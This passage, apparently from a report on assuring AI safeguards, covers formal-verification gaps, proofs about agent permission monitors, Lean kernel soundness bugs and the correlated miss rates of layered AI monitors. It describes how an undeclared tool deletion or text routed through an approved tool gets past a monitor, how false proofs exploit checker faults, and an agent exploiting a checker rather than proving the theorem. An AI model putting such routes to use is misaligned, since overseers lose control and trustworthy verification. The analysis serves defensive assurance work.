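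SP1's implementation of JALR did have a bug. RISC-V adds two numbers to find where to jump, then sets the lowest bit of the sum to zero, so a sum of 1001 means a jump to 1000. SP1 left out the second step and rejected any address not divisible by 4, so it crashed on 1001. The theorem assumed that the sum was already divisible by 4, which excluded every case where the missing step mattered. The standard RISC-V test suite exposed the bug, and Succinct fixed it in its next release.

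Whether this bug matters depends on the claim. The verification was meant to show that SP1 never accepts a wrongly executed instruction, and a crash doesn't violate that claim, though it would violate a claim that SP1 can run every valid program. An attacker might also use such a crash to stop the service. The 51 proofs alone don't rule out wrong results, because each covers one instruction in isolation. Succinct's announcement listed the machinery that joins the steps, and the consistency of memory between them, as unverified assumptions. Gunton credits Succinct for that list but still finds "significant misleading statements" in the announcement.

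Alex Hicks found the SLTI and loading errors by having an AI agent list every theorem with its goal and assumptions and compare them with the RISC-V specification. Much of proof reading can apparently be automated this way, but a person still has to decide whether the theorem is the one the safety claim needs.

### The dispute over libcrux

In February 2026, Cryspen and Symbolic Software disagreed in public about what "verified" meant for libcrux, Cryspen's cryptographic library. The library includes ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. Symbolic Software, which sells security audits, had published several vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries.

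*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) gives Cryspen's position that the guarantees cover only the verified modules. Everything else needs careful review and testing, including the unverified code, the Rust compiler, the proof system F*, and hax, the tool that translates Rust into F*. The bugs Bhargavan discusses were in unverified parts, and "no bugs have been found in the verified code". The statement also discloses that the developers of HACL*, an older library, had twice found errors in the specifications they were proving the code against.

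The critics answered on the same day. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes three errors in the ML-KEM specification and proofs:

- The specification of decompression uses the wrong rounding constant. In one setting, zero decompresses to 832 instead of 0.
- The specification of encryption adds numbers in two different representations without converting them first.
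- A lemma, or intermediate theorem, states that 12-bit values, which go up to 4095, fit in a single bit.

In the first two cases, the specification was wrong and the running code was right. A finished proof would have exposed the mismatch, but the build settings made F* accept the relevant modules without checking their proofs. Cryspen's status page listed the module with the false lemma as verified for correctness.

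These three findings do not show that Cryspen's running code is wrong, because Symbolic Software identified no input on which they caused it to give a wrong answer. The critics have the better case about the assurance, since an approver who reads "verified" expects that somebody has checked the proof. The two sides also disagree on a matter of fact. Bhargavan writes that all the code must be reverified before any change is merged, while the critics found no automated build that switched on the slower proofs. Anyone with the repository can check this by reading the build settings.

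The critics later counted 13 vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports that one of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Calling a wrong specification a vulnerability stretches the term when the code itself runs correctly. The same types of failure occurred in Amazon's verified library, but the two projects differed in how clearly they documented the limits of their verification and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

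Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) examines hax, which translates Rust code into F*. The proofs are about the translation, so they apply to the running program only if the translation has the same meaning as the Rust code. For example, the translation follows the behavior of a Rust test build, which stops when a sum is too large for its type. Users run the release build, which silently wraps around instead, so that 255 + 1 becomes 0 in a one-byte number.

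Developers can also write an assumption into the code. It has no effect when the program runs, but F* treats it as an axiom. In one demonstration, the code sets a bit to 1 and then assumes that it is 0. F* reports that everything is verified, because anything follows from a contradiction. The critics wrote these demonstrations themselves, so the examples show what hax can miss but aren't evidence of errors in libcrux. For simple functions with bounded loops and precise specifications, the critics found that hax "verifies what it claims to verify".

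### Proofs about agent safeguards

Safeguards for AI agents now come with proofs too, and the same five steps apply. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a language for writing an agent's permissions and a monitor that enforces them. In its main example, an agent may send Alice the public part of a private report only once. Ordinary Python code passes each proposed action to a core written in Lean. The core checks the recipient, the number of earlier attempts and which tool produced the text.

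The paper's main theorem states conditions under which every sequence of actions allowed by the old policy is still allowed after the permissions change. In a test on 51 changes, the checks certified all 21 that preserved the declared workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. But the checks also certify raising the limit on sending from one to two, which allows the second send that the task forbids. An approver who took "certified" to mean "safe" would miss this problem. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues stress that preserving workflows and preventing harm are separate requirements.

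Other theorems do concern safety. For example, no permission is used more often than its limit, and each approval for a specific action works only once. These depend on a trusted base that the paper sets out in detail:

- The Python layer must carry out exactly the action that Lean checked.
- Each tool must do only what its declaration states. In one experiment, a tool that deleted more items than it declared got an undeclared deletion past the monitor.
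- The labels that mark data as public or confidential must be right.
- Lean's compiler and runtime must work, and the runtime is where lean-zip's buffer overflow was.

The specification also had a gap, although the proofs were sound throughout. The monitor could enforce only the written policy, and the first version required the text sent to Alice to be public but not to come from the tool that removes the private fields. When the researchers replayed actions that models had proposed in trials, this version let through five messages with text from elsewhere. A new rule blocked all five, but it checks only which tool produced the text, so an attacker's text still gets through if the agent first runs it through that tool.

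In *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures*, McCann (2026) describes a wrapper that checks everything an AI program tries to do to the outside world. McCann proves that, whatever the program, no outside effect happens without a successful check first. If a check fails, the program loops forever without doing anything. McCann also proves that if all the checks succeed, the program produces the same results as it would without the wrapper. The development has 454 theorems and no unfinished lemmas.

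In the first theorem, "safe" means that a check came before the effect. The theorem would hold even if the policy approved every request, so it shows that the wrapper is always invoked in the model, but not whether the rules are good. McCann also proves that such a wrapper "strictly subsumes" filtering by content. That is correct under this definition of safety, but a content filter could stop a password in a permitted email that the wrapper alone would let through.

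The proofs are about a mathematical model. To link the model to the software that runs, a test ran more than 70,000 random sequences of instructions through both the runtime and a verified specification of the interpreter, and their results never differed. If the sequences were independent, the rate of disagreement on sequences like these is probably below 1 in 23,000, at 95 percent confidence. That is good evidence about ordinary faults but, as with other tests, much weaker evidence about attacks. The claim about the deployed system therefore rests partly on testing, even though every theorem is fully proved. McCann acknowledges that the theorems are not end-to-end guarantees about compiled programs.

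### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious proposal of this kind extends proofs from software to the outside world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
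- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model.

The approach does not require anyone to understand how the AI works, because the verifier can check its outputs instead.

Like Bloomfield and Rushby, Dalrymple and colleagues consider testing alone inadequate for the most demanding claims, and they add that a highly capable system may recognise that it is being tested. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison supports using models in design, but it gives less support to formal proof because engineers also used safety margins and inspections to reduce failures.

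Critics object that the hard part is getting the world model and the specification right. AI systems are getting better at writing proofs, but a flawless proof about a wrong model guarantees nothing about the world. Suppose the specification is that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so the model would have to include a large part of human life. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge both difficulties and note that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that have to come from observation.

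Part of their reply to the objection about the world model is that a model can include its own uncertainty, so it doesn't have to be exact. To model a pedestrian, for instance, engineers could allow for every path a person might take at up to 3 metres per second, and require a robot to avoid a collision on all of them. The guarantee then holds without any prediction of the pedestrian's path, but it fails if the pedestrian runs faster. A model that allows for too much may also leave the robot unable to move.

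The uncertainty also affects the size of the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a policy proved safe for *n* steps is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)^*n*.

With *ε* = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this is only 37 percent. Raising it to 99 percent requires an *ε* of about 0.00001. The formula shows how an error in the model weakens the guarantee, but someone still has to establish *ε* from real-world evidence, which brings back the problem of showing by observation that failures are very rare.

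Another argument is that sufficiently accurate models must be possible, because an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans would need to predict the world reliably. But an attacker needs to predict only the results of one plan that works, whereas the guarantee needs a model that covers every dangerous plan. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form that people cannot inspect, and they would need the model before they could safely use the AI.

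Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. They add that if no model is accurate enough to guarantee a specification, presumably nothing else can guarantee it either. Both points are reasonable. Explicitness is a supporting property because it makes assumptions easier to challenge, but it doesn't make them true. Most other methods aim only to reduce risk, so they can be useful without offering a guarantee.

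The critics show that nobody has a world model or specification good enough for open-ended harms such as bad advice, but not that guarantees are unattainable in narrow settings. Engineers already build adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers. The proponents show what a guarantee would have to contain, which is useful to an assessor even if nobody can yet provide one. An assessor reviewing a proposed guarantee about a power grid or a laboratory should spend most of their time on the model and the specification.

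Research funding has moved towards software, where the model is easier to get right. The UK research agency ARIA had planned to demonstrate quantitative guarantees for AI in physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that this part of the programme will now focus mainly on cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove widely used software and hardware correct. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* attributes the change to AI agents now writing software much faster than anyone can verify it. The control of physical systems remains on the list of possible applications, so the change does not mean that ARIA considers the original aim impossible.

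## Proof checkers: how much a small kernel and a second checker add

A machine-checked proof is evidence only if the program that checked it works. That program is part of the trusted base of every verified safeguard, and people often justify trusting it by its small size. Anderson's third condition also requires small size, so proof checkers are a good test of how much simplicity contributes to assurance.

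### Untrusted search and a trusted kernel

A proof assistant such as Lean separates finding a proof from checking it. The proof can come from a mathematician, a program that tries standard moves, or an AI model that makes thousands of attempts. Nobody has to trust the search, because a part of the proof assistant called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules of logic. For example, if a step concludes that a file is read-only, the kernel might need earlier steps that establish "if the folder is locked, the file is read-only" and "the folder is locked". If either is missing, the kernel rejects the proof.

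The approver relies on the claim that every theorem the kernel accepts follows from the axioms listed with it. This claim matters more now that AI systems write proofs too long for anyone to read. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that people needed about 20 work-years to write the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about 500,000 lines long. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

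Lean can also export a finished proof as a file so that a separate program can check it again. The main external checker is Nanoda, a Rust program by Chris Bailey. Another, lean4lean by Mario Carneiro, is written in Lean itself.

Some proof assistants do without such files. Lawrence Paulson's blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) describes Robin Milner's older design, in which the programming language ensures that only the kernel can create a theorem. The assistant then doesn't need to store the proof, which saves a lot of memory but leaves a second program with nothing to recheck.

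### What smallness contributes

A small kernel is easier to review, because one person can read all of it, and easier to rewrite from scratch. By late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena, a site where Lean publishes test results for proof checkers, listed 36 checkers, including versions in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. According to slides that Lean (2026) published in June, independent kernels are useful because a disagreement between two of them about a proof exposes a bug that neither would have caught alone.

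A small kernel can still be wrong, and a very large one would serve just as well if it were correct, so smallness is a supporting property.

Reimplemented kernels can have bugs too. Nine of the 36 checkers in the Arena accepted at least one of its 97 invalid proofs, and six of them accepted the same one. Lean's official kernel and Nanoda rejected all 97. But a test suite covers only mistakes that somebody has already thought of, and in 2026 people quickly found new ones.

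### The kernel bugs of 2026

A soundness bug is a fault that lets a checker accept a false theorem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that Lean had very few soundness bugs for many years, until AI models became good at finding them. The same happened to other proof assistants. AI-assisted searches found seven kernel bugs in Rocq (formerly Coq).

On 22 July, Lean fixed one such bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). Exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. This is a realistic threat because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it, so opening someone else's proof may run their code. But such a program already had cruder ways to get a false proof accepted, so the bug added little danger.

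The next case was more serious. The Collatz conjecture is that repeatedly halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance. It had no marked gaps, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of Nanoda accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced it to a bug in Lean's kernel, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

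The proof exploited one fault in Lean's official kernel and a different one in Nanoda. According to Lean's release notes for the fix (Lean, 2026), Nanoda did not have the kernel's fault. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel skipped a check on part of a complicated kind of definition. Nanoda made that check but omitted a different one. Nanoda's fault had already been public for some days, and a fix was available, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

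Brossard's (2026) security advisory, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, differs from Lean's notes. It describes one flaw that rechecking with Nanoda failed to catch, and it states on 2 August that no stable release contained the fix. Lean's notes describe two faults and accompany a stable release dated 28 July. I prefer Lean's notes because they come from the people who repaired the kernel, and the postmortem identifies a separate repair for each fault. An approver who relied on the advisory would conclude that a second checker was useless against this bug, but on Lean's account it would have worked if the user had updated it.

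Brossard is right about the stakes, though. The highest level of Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, requires a mathematical proof that the design meets its specification. A kernel bug puts such proofs in doubt until someone rechecks them with a repaired kernel, although rechecking an old proof is far easier than writing a new one.

In September, Lean (2026) announced fixes for three more ways to prove a false theorem. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found all three using the company's internal models. Together with the Collatz case, they show that a second checker's performance can vary greatly from case to case.

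| Fault in Lean | What happened with other checkers |
|---|---|
| A skipped check in a complicated kind of definition (the Collatz case) | An old Nanoda accepted the false proof because of its own separate fault; lean4lean had the same fault as Lean |
| Verdicts that depended on the order of earlier queries | Nanoda rejected both false proofs that an AI agent built |
| A missing check on one kind of expression | Nanoda accepted the false proof too; lean4lean probably did not have the fault |
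| An overflowing counter in the Lean runtime | Checkers that do not use that runtime were unaffected |

Lean4lean shared the Collatz fault because Carneiro had ported that part of its code from the official kernel. A checker with its own authors and programming language can therefore still inherit a mistake.

### Paulson's objection

Paulson doubts that external checkers are worthwhile. He wrote in July that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and he compared storing proofs for such checkers to towing a spare car that also breaks down.

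Nanoda's record is better than this suggests. It had rejected a false proof that exploited an earlier bug in Lean's kernel, and in September it rejected two more. But Paulson's objection has some merit, because both checkers failed in the Collatz case, which was a public test of the arrangement.

Paulson also complains that systems which store proofs put too much into the kernel. The Collatz bug is evidence for this, since it was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types, a convenient way to define complicated structures. Breitner describes the bookkeeping for them as "hairy" and considers it a likely place for bugs. He later wrote a tool that constructs any of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones, so much of this code apparently doesn't have to be in the kernel.

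A smaller kernel would probably not have had this bug, which is the best argument for simplicity in this episode. But Paulson acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle, the proof assistant he helped create, even though it follows Milner's approach. An approver who hears that a kernel is small should ask which features it contains and who has examined the complicated ones.

### Accidental errors and deliberate searches

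A second checker protects against accidental errors much better than against somebody who is trying to defeat both checkers.

Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts 1 in 10,000 flawed proofs, and their faults are unrelated. The probabilities multiply, so an accidental error gets past both about once in 100 million flawed proofs. But an attacker can look for a fault in one checker, then in the other, and write a single proof that exploits both. The effort of this search mostly adds up. If finding each fault takes an AI agent a week, defeating both takes about two weeks, plus the work of combining them.

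Lean's record fits this distinction. Someone writing proofs in the ordinary way could not have triggered the Collatz bug, because the part of Lean that reads a user's file would have caught the bad definition. Triggering it took a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel. All three September faults also needed deliberately constructed input. These bugs therefore posed little danger to a developer who checks only their own honest work.

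De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the Collatz proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both checkers. The advice is sound, because public bug reports help attackers find bugs to exploit. Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that the proof exploited a recently reported fault in Nanoda, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

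It is less clear how often AI systems will search for such faults on their own. An agent under pressure to deliver a proof might find it easier to exploit the checker than to prove the theorem. Breitner had not seen any agent try this in Lean without being asked. That is somewhat reassuring about today's agents, but an approver can't base a claim on it, especially when a supplier or an AI system benefits from having its proof accepted. In that situation, the claim should state that the proof may come from an adversary.

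### Comparator's stated guarantee

Comparator, which Lean launched in June 2026, is designed for that situation. The user writes a challenge file containing the theorem without a proof, and someone else supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator builds each file in a sandbox, exports the results and compares them. Lean's documentation, *Comparator*, is a good model for documenting other safeguards because it states what the tool guarantees and what it assumes.

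If the run succeeds, the guarantee is that every listed theorem in the solution:

- proves the same statement as in the challenge
- uses no axioms outside a permitted list
- passes Lean's kernel.

The guarantee holds under six assumptions:

1. The user controls or trusts the challenge file's imports and the project's build settings.
2. The user has not already compiled the solution or any other suspect file, which could have altered the challenge.
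3. The sandboxing program, landrun, and the export program are installed where Comparator can find them.
4. Landrun works correctly on the user's machine, and the solution does not exploit a bug to escape from it.
5. Lean's kernel is correct.
6. The user is not running Comparator from a privileged account.

The guarantee depends on a sandbox, landrun, but does not require the kernel to be small. Landrun had a known weakness, and the documented command includes settings that guard against it. A user who shortens the command could lose that protection without any visible change in the result.

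Turning on Nanoda as a second checker weakens the assumption from "Lean's kernel is correct" to "at least one of Lean's kernel and Nanoda is correct". The weaker assumption still holds if Lean's kernel has a bug and Nanoda does not. It failed for the Collatz proof with an old copy of Nanoda, because both checkers had a fault.

Comparator also blocks many attacks without Nanoda, because it never runs the solution's own programs in the process that gives the verdict. The August release notes from Lean (2026) list five definite soundness faults, including the two from July. Only two of the five could affect Comparator's users, and the notes recommend an external checker against faults of that kind.

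The guarantee does not cover whether the challenge matches what the user wants to know. For example, a user might leave a blank for the answer and request a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when the answer is, expecting "true" or "false" in the blank. A solver can instead fill in "the Riemann hypothesis" and pass every check by proving, trivially, that the hypothesis is true exactly when the hypothesis is true. The documentation therefore tells users to have a further verifier, possibly a person, look at any answer that fills in a blank.

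### When the compiler and the logic disagree

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the proof exploited a function that extracts part of a text. When the part started at an astronomically large position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled version gave the whole original. Using both results in one proof produced a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

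The kernel correctly accepted the short proof, which followed from its axioms, but one of those axioms was false. Lean lets a proof settle a calculation by running compiled code, which is faster than working through the logic. Whenever a proof does this, Lean adds an axiom that amounts to trusting the compiled result.

One Lean command lists a theorem's axioms, and here it would have shown the extra axiom next to the three standard ones. An approver has no reason to skip this check, whatever else they know about the checker. Comparator would also have rejected the proof if its permitted list contained only the three standard axioms. Lean's developers fixed the disagreement within days of the report.

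The kernel is itself a program, so it also depends on compiled code. The buffer overflow found through lean-zip and the counter overflow in September were both in Lean's runtime. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, the counter overflow could corrupt the official kernel and make it accept a false theorem. Reading the kernel's source code would not have exposed this fault, however short the code was.

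### Checkers with their own proofs

After the summer's bugs, Lean's developers had a checker proved correct, which Anderson's third condition was meant to make possible. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude, under close supervision by Breitner, wrote a new checker called con-leche and a proof of its consistency. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning an interpretation in which all of it is true, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction.

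This rules out programming mistakes in the checker's logic, so being small matters less for Con-leche than for an unverified kernel.

The proof assumes that set theory is consistent. It was checked by Lean's official kernel, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let an invalid proof through. Other checkers can recheck it. The theorem also doesn't cover the compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a running program.

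To reduce that last risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The result, con-ron, uses a different compiler and runtime, and De Moura considers it very unlikely that the same bug would appear in both checkers' compilers or runtimes. As with Nanoda, this argument is stronger for accidents than for attacks. But to fool both checkers, an attacker can no longer rely on a mistake in their logic and has to find a usable fault in each one's compiler or runtime.

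The September release of Lean had only the official kernel built in. By October, Lean shipped with four more, and a single command runs a proof through all of them. The command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption, which might cause the ordinary version to give a wrong answer.

### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, using four criteria set out the week before in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Xena blog.

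**The formal statement has to match the intended claim.** Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The Riemann hypothesis was already stated in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and experts had vetted the statement.

Safeguards rarely have this advantage. The recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups is a closer comparison. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. A specification written for one company's agent may have had even fewer readers.

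**The code has to compile.** Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's proof and got the same exported file. Proofs of this size can be hard to compile. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he declined to make any claim about it until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files.

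**The code has to prove exactly that statement.** Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement and importing only Mathlib. Comparator and a similar mode of con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also compared the Mathlib files used in the build with the official copies and found them byte-for-byte identical. Without that check, somebody could have altered a definition without changing the theorem's wording.

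**The proof has to be valid.** Sutherland confirmed that the proof used only the three standard axioms. Nanoda accepted the exported proof after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche after just over three minutes on 64. Lean4lean accepted all 175,187 modules, although five hit a step limit and had to be run again. The official kernel, con-ron and several checkers from other developers also accepted the proof. All the checks that the communities cite ran on the exported file, which contains no programs that could interfere with a checker.

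The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not check the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it, so they neither accepted nor rejected it. A newer con-leche accepted the proof the same day. Con-leche's consistency theorem guarantees that it never accepts a contradiction, but not that it can handle every valid proof. When a checker doesn't accept a proof, an approver should find out whether it rejected the proof or was unable to check it.

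A false proof would have had to exploit a fault in each of the unverified checkers and also get past two checkers whose logic has been proved correct. An accidental error would be very unlikely to do that. A deliberate attack would have needed everything that defeated Lean and Nanoda in July, plus at least one fault in a compiler or runtime. The Lean and Mathlib communities had good grounds for declaring "full confidence" in the result, even though nobody had read the 17 million lines.

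## Monitors: measuring whether safeguards fail independently

Companies that distrust a single monitor often add a second from another vendor, hoping it will have different weaknesses. If each monitor misses 10 percent of an agent's harmful actions, a company may multiply the two rates and claim that only 1 percent get past both.

The claim depends on a low joint miss rate, which is how often both monitors miss the same harmful action. By the removal test, the monitors don't have to be independent of the model they guard. Two monitors built on the agent's own model would suffice if somebody had measured their joint miss rate and found it low enough. Separate weights and training make a low rate more plausible, so they are at most supporting properties. Separate control matters for tamper resistance, because the claim fails at any miss rate if the model can switch off its monitor.

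### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers once hoped that separately written versions of an ordinary program would fail independently. In N-version programming, several people each write a version of the same program, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. The reliability estimates assumed independent failures, and Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

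Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program, and students at the University of California at Irvine wrote 18. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

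Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together in about 127 of the million tests. They failed together in 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction.

Versions written at different universities still failed on the same tests. One Virginia version failed on 323 tests, and one Irvine version failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they probably would not have failed on the same test even once.

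Some of the shared mistakes were in the geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. But a shared mistake doesn't always cause shared failures. Four versions compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. Each failed between 71 and 206 times as a result, but two or more of them failed on the same test only eight times. An assessor therefore has to count joint failures, because a list of common flaws doesn't predict them.

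The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that they are useless.

### Why separately built safeguards fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that independently developed versions of a program can fail together simply because some inputs are harder than others.

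Applied to monitors, the argument starts with the difficulty *θ*(*x*) of a harmful action *x*. This is the probability that a monitor picked at random, from all those that developers might build for the job, would miss *x*. Two monitors picked separately both miss *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². The joint miss rate is the average of this over all harmful actions. Since the variance of *θ* is E[*θ*²] − (E[*θ*])²,

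joint miss rate = E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*).

The squared mean is what independence predicts, and the variance of difficulty is the excess.

Suppose that 90 percent of harmful actions are easy, so a monitor misses each with probability 5 percent, and that the other 10 percent are hard, with a miss probability of 55 percent. The average miss rate is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 10 percent,

and the joint miss rate is

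0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25 percent.

The joint rate is 3.25 percent, which is the 1 percent expected under independence plus a variance of 2.25 percent. Adding a third monitor picked the same way would lower it to about 1.7 percent, compared with the 0.1 percent expected under independence.

In this model, failures are independent only if every action is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. A filter that misses 5 percent of everything at random meets this condition. Its misses are independent of any other safeguard's because they occur at random regardless of the action, so failure independence doesn't require determinism.

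The formula gives an average over all the pairs that developers might build, so a particular pair can do better or worse. Different kinds of safeguard may also find different actions hard. If *A* and *B* are two kinds, the same calculation gives

joint miss rate = E[*θ*_A] × E[*θ*_B] + Cov(*θ*_A, *θ*_B).

If actions that are hard for a set of rules tend to be easy for a language model, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than independence predicts. This is the best theoretical reason for combining different kinds of safeguard. But an assessor can't use the formula to find the covariance for two real products.

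### What two separate miss rates establish

An approver often has a miss rate for each monitor and nothing about how they fail together. The Fréchet bounds give the range of joint miss rates that two separate rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ allow:

max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₂).

The joint rate is highest when the less accurate monitor misses everything the better one misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the example of error rates of 10 and 5 percent. If the errors were independent, the joint rate would be 0.5 percent, but it could be as high as 5 percent. Without data on how often both monitors fail together, the approver can claim no more than the better monitor achieves alone. Even that claim requires both rates to be measured on the same kind of actions, and two vendors' own test sets may differ in this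 respect.

Testers can check whether two monitors fail independently by running both on the same harmful cases and counting the ones both miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, describe an experiment that does not measure this. A tester attacks each safeguard separately, notes which kinds of harmful request eventually got past each, and compares the lists. But the tester writes different prompts for each safeguard, so one safeguard might have stopped a prompt that fooled the other. An earlier version of their work made this mistake, reporting such results as failures "on the same inputs".

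### One rule layer and four judges

Yang ran this kind of count on the 1,119 agent actions described in the section on filters. Of these, 560 were harmful, 379 were harmless and 180 deserved only a warning. Four language models and AgentTrust's 174 rules judged every action. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus.

The rules missed 13.4 percent of the 560 harmful actions, and Opus and Haiku each missed 10.5 percent. If the rules and Opus failed independently, both would miss 1.4 percent of the actions; in fact both missed 1.3 percent, or 7 actions. If Opus and Haiku failed independently, both would miss 1.1 percent, but both missed 5.2 percent, or 29 actions.

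Haiku missed almost half of the 59 harmful actions that Opus missed, although it missed only about a tenth of harmful actions overall. The rules missed 12 percent of those 59, close to their overall miss rate.

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent layers. This is how many independent safeguards, each with the stack's typical miss rate, would produce the joint miss rate that was observed:

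*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*),

where *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For Haiku and Opus,

*n* = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.105) ≈ 1.32.

For the rules and Opus, *g* is √(0.134 × 0.105) ≈ 0.119, and

*n* = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) ≈ 2.06.

Two safeguards score 2 if they fail independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same cases. If their separate miss rates differ, the lowest possible score is a little above 1. Haiku and Opus together score about one and a third, so using both adds about a third of a layer to using either alone.

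The table gives joint misses out of 560, counted two ways. A safeguard could also answer "review", which refers the action to a person. A referral is a catch under the lenient count and a miss under the strict count.

| Stack | Joint misses, lenient | Joint misses, strict | Equivalent layers, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 35 | 1.32 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 49 | 53 | 1.22 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 6 | 27 | 1.34 |
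| All four judges | 5 | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 7 | 2.09 |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 2 | 10 | 1.88 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2 | 2.77 |

Four judges together were equivalent to fewer than two independent layers. Using a judge from a different vendor helped little. Yang later ran a DeepSeek judge with GPT-5.5 on two of the three sets of actions, and the pair was equivalent to 1.26 independent layers on the strict count, about the same as two Claude models. The two judges tended to miss the same actions even though they had different developers.

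### How referrals changed the conclusions

GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a person. The other judges referred between 2 and 17, and the rules referred 3. GPT-5.5 was by far the best judge on the lenient count, which treats referrals as caught, with a miss rate of 1.4 percent. Its miss rate rose to 9.8 percent, typical of the judges, on the strict count, which treats referrals as missed.

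Five of Yang's conclusions changed with the method of counting, and each time the lenient count made GPT-5.5 look better. For example, adding GPT-5.5 to the three Claude judges appeared to increase the number of harmful actions caught by 21, but 8 of those were referrals. The apparent advantage of mixing vendors also shrank by about half under the stricter count.

Neither count is right for every company. A referral prevents harm only if the action waits until a person reviews it and that person decides correctly. Yang's stack had no human reviewer, so the study can't show how often referrals would prevent harm. The safety claim should therefore state what happens to referred actions, and the miss rate should be calculated on that basis.

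### How far Yang's result goes

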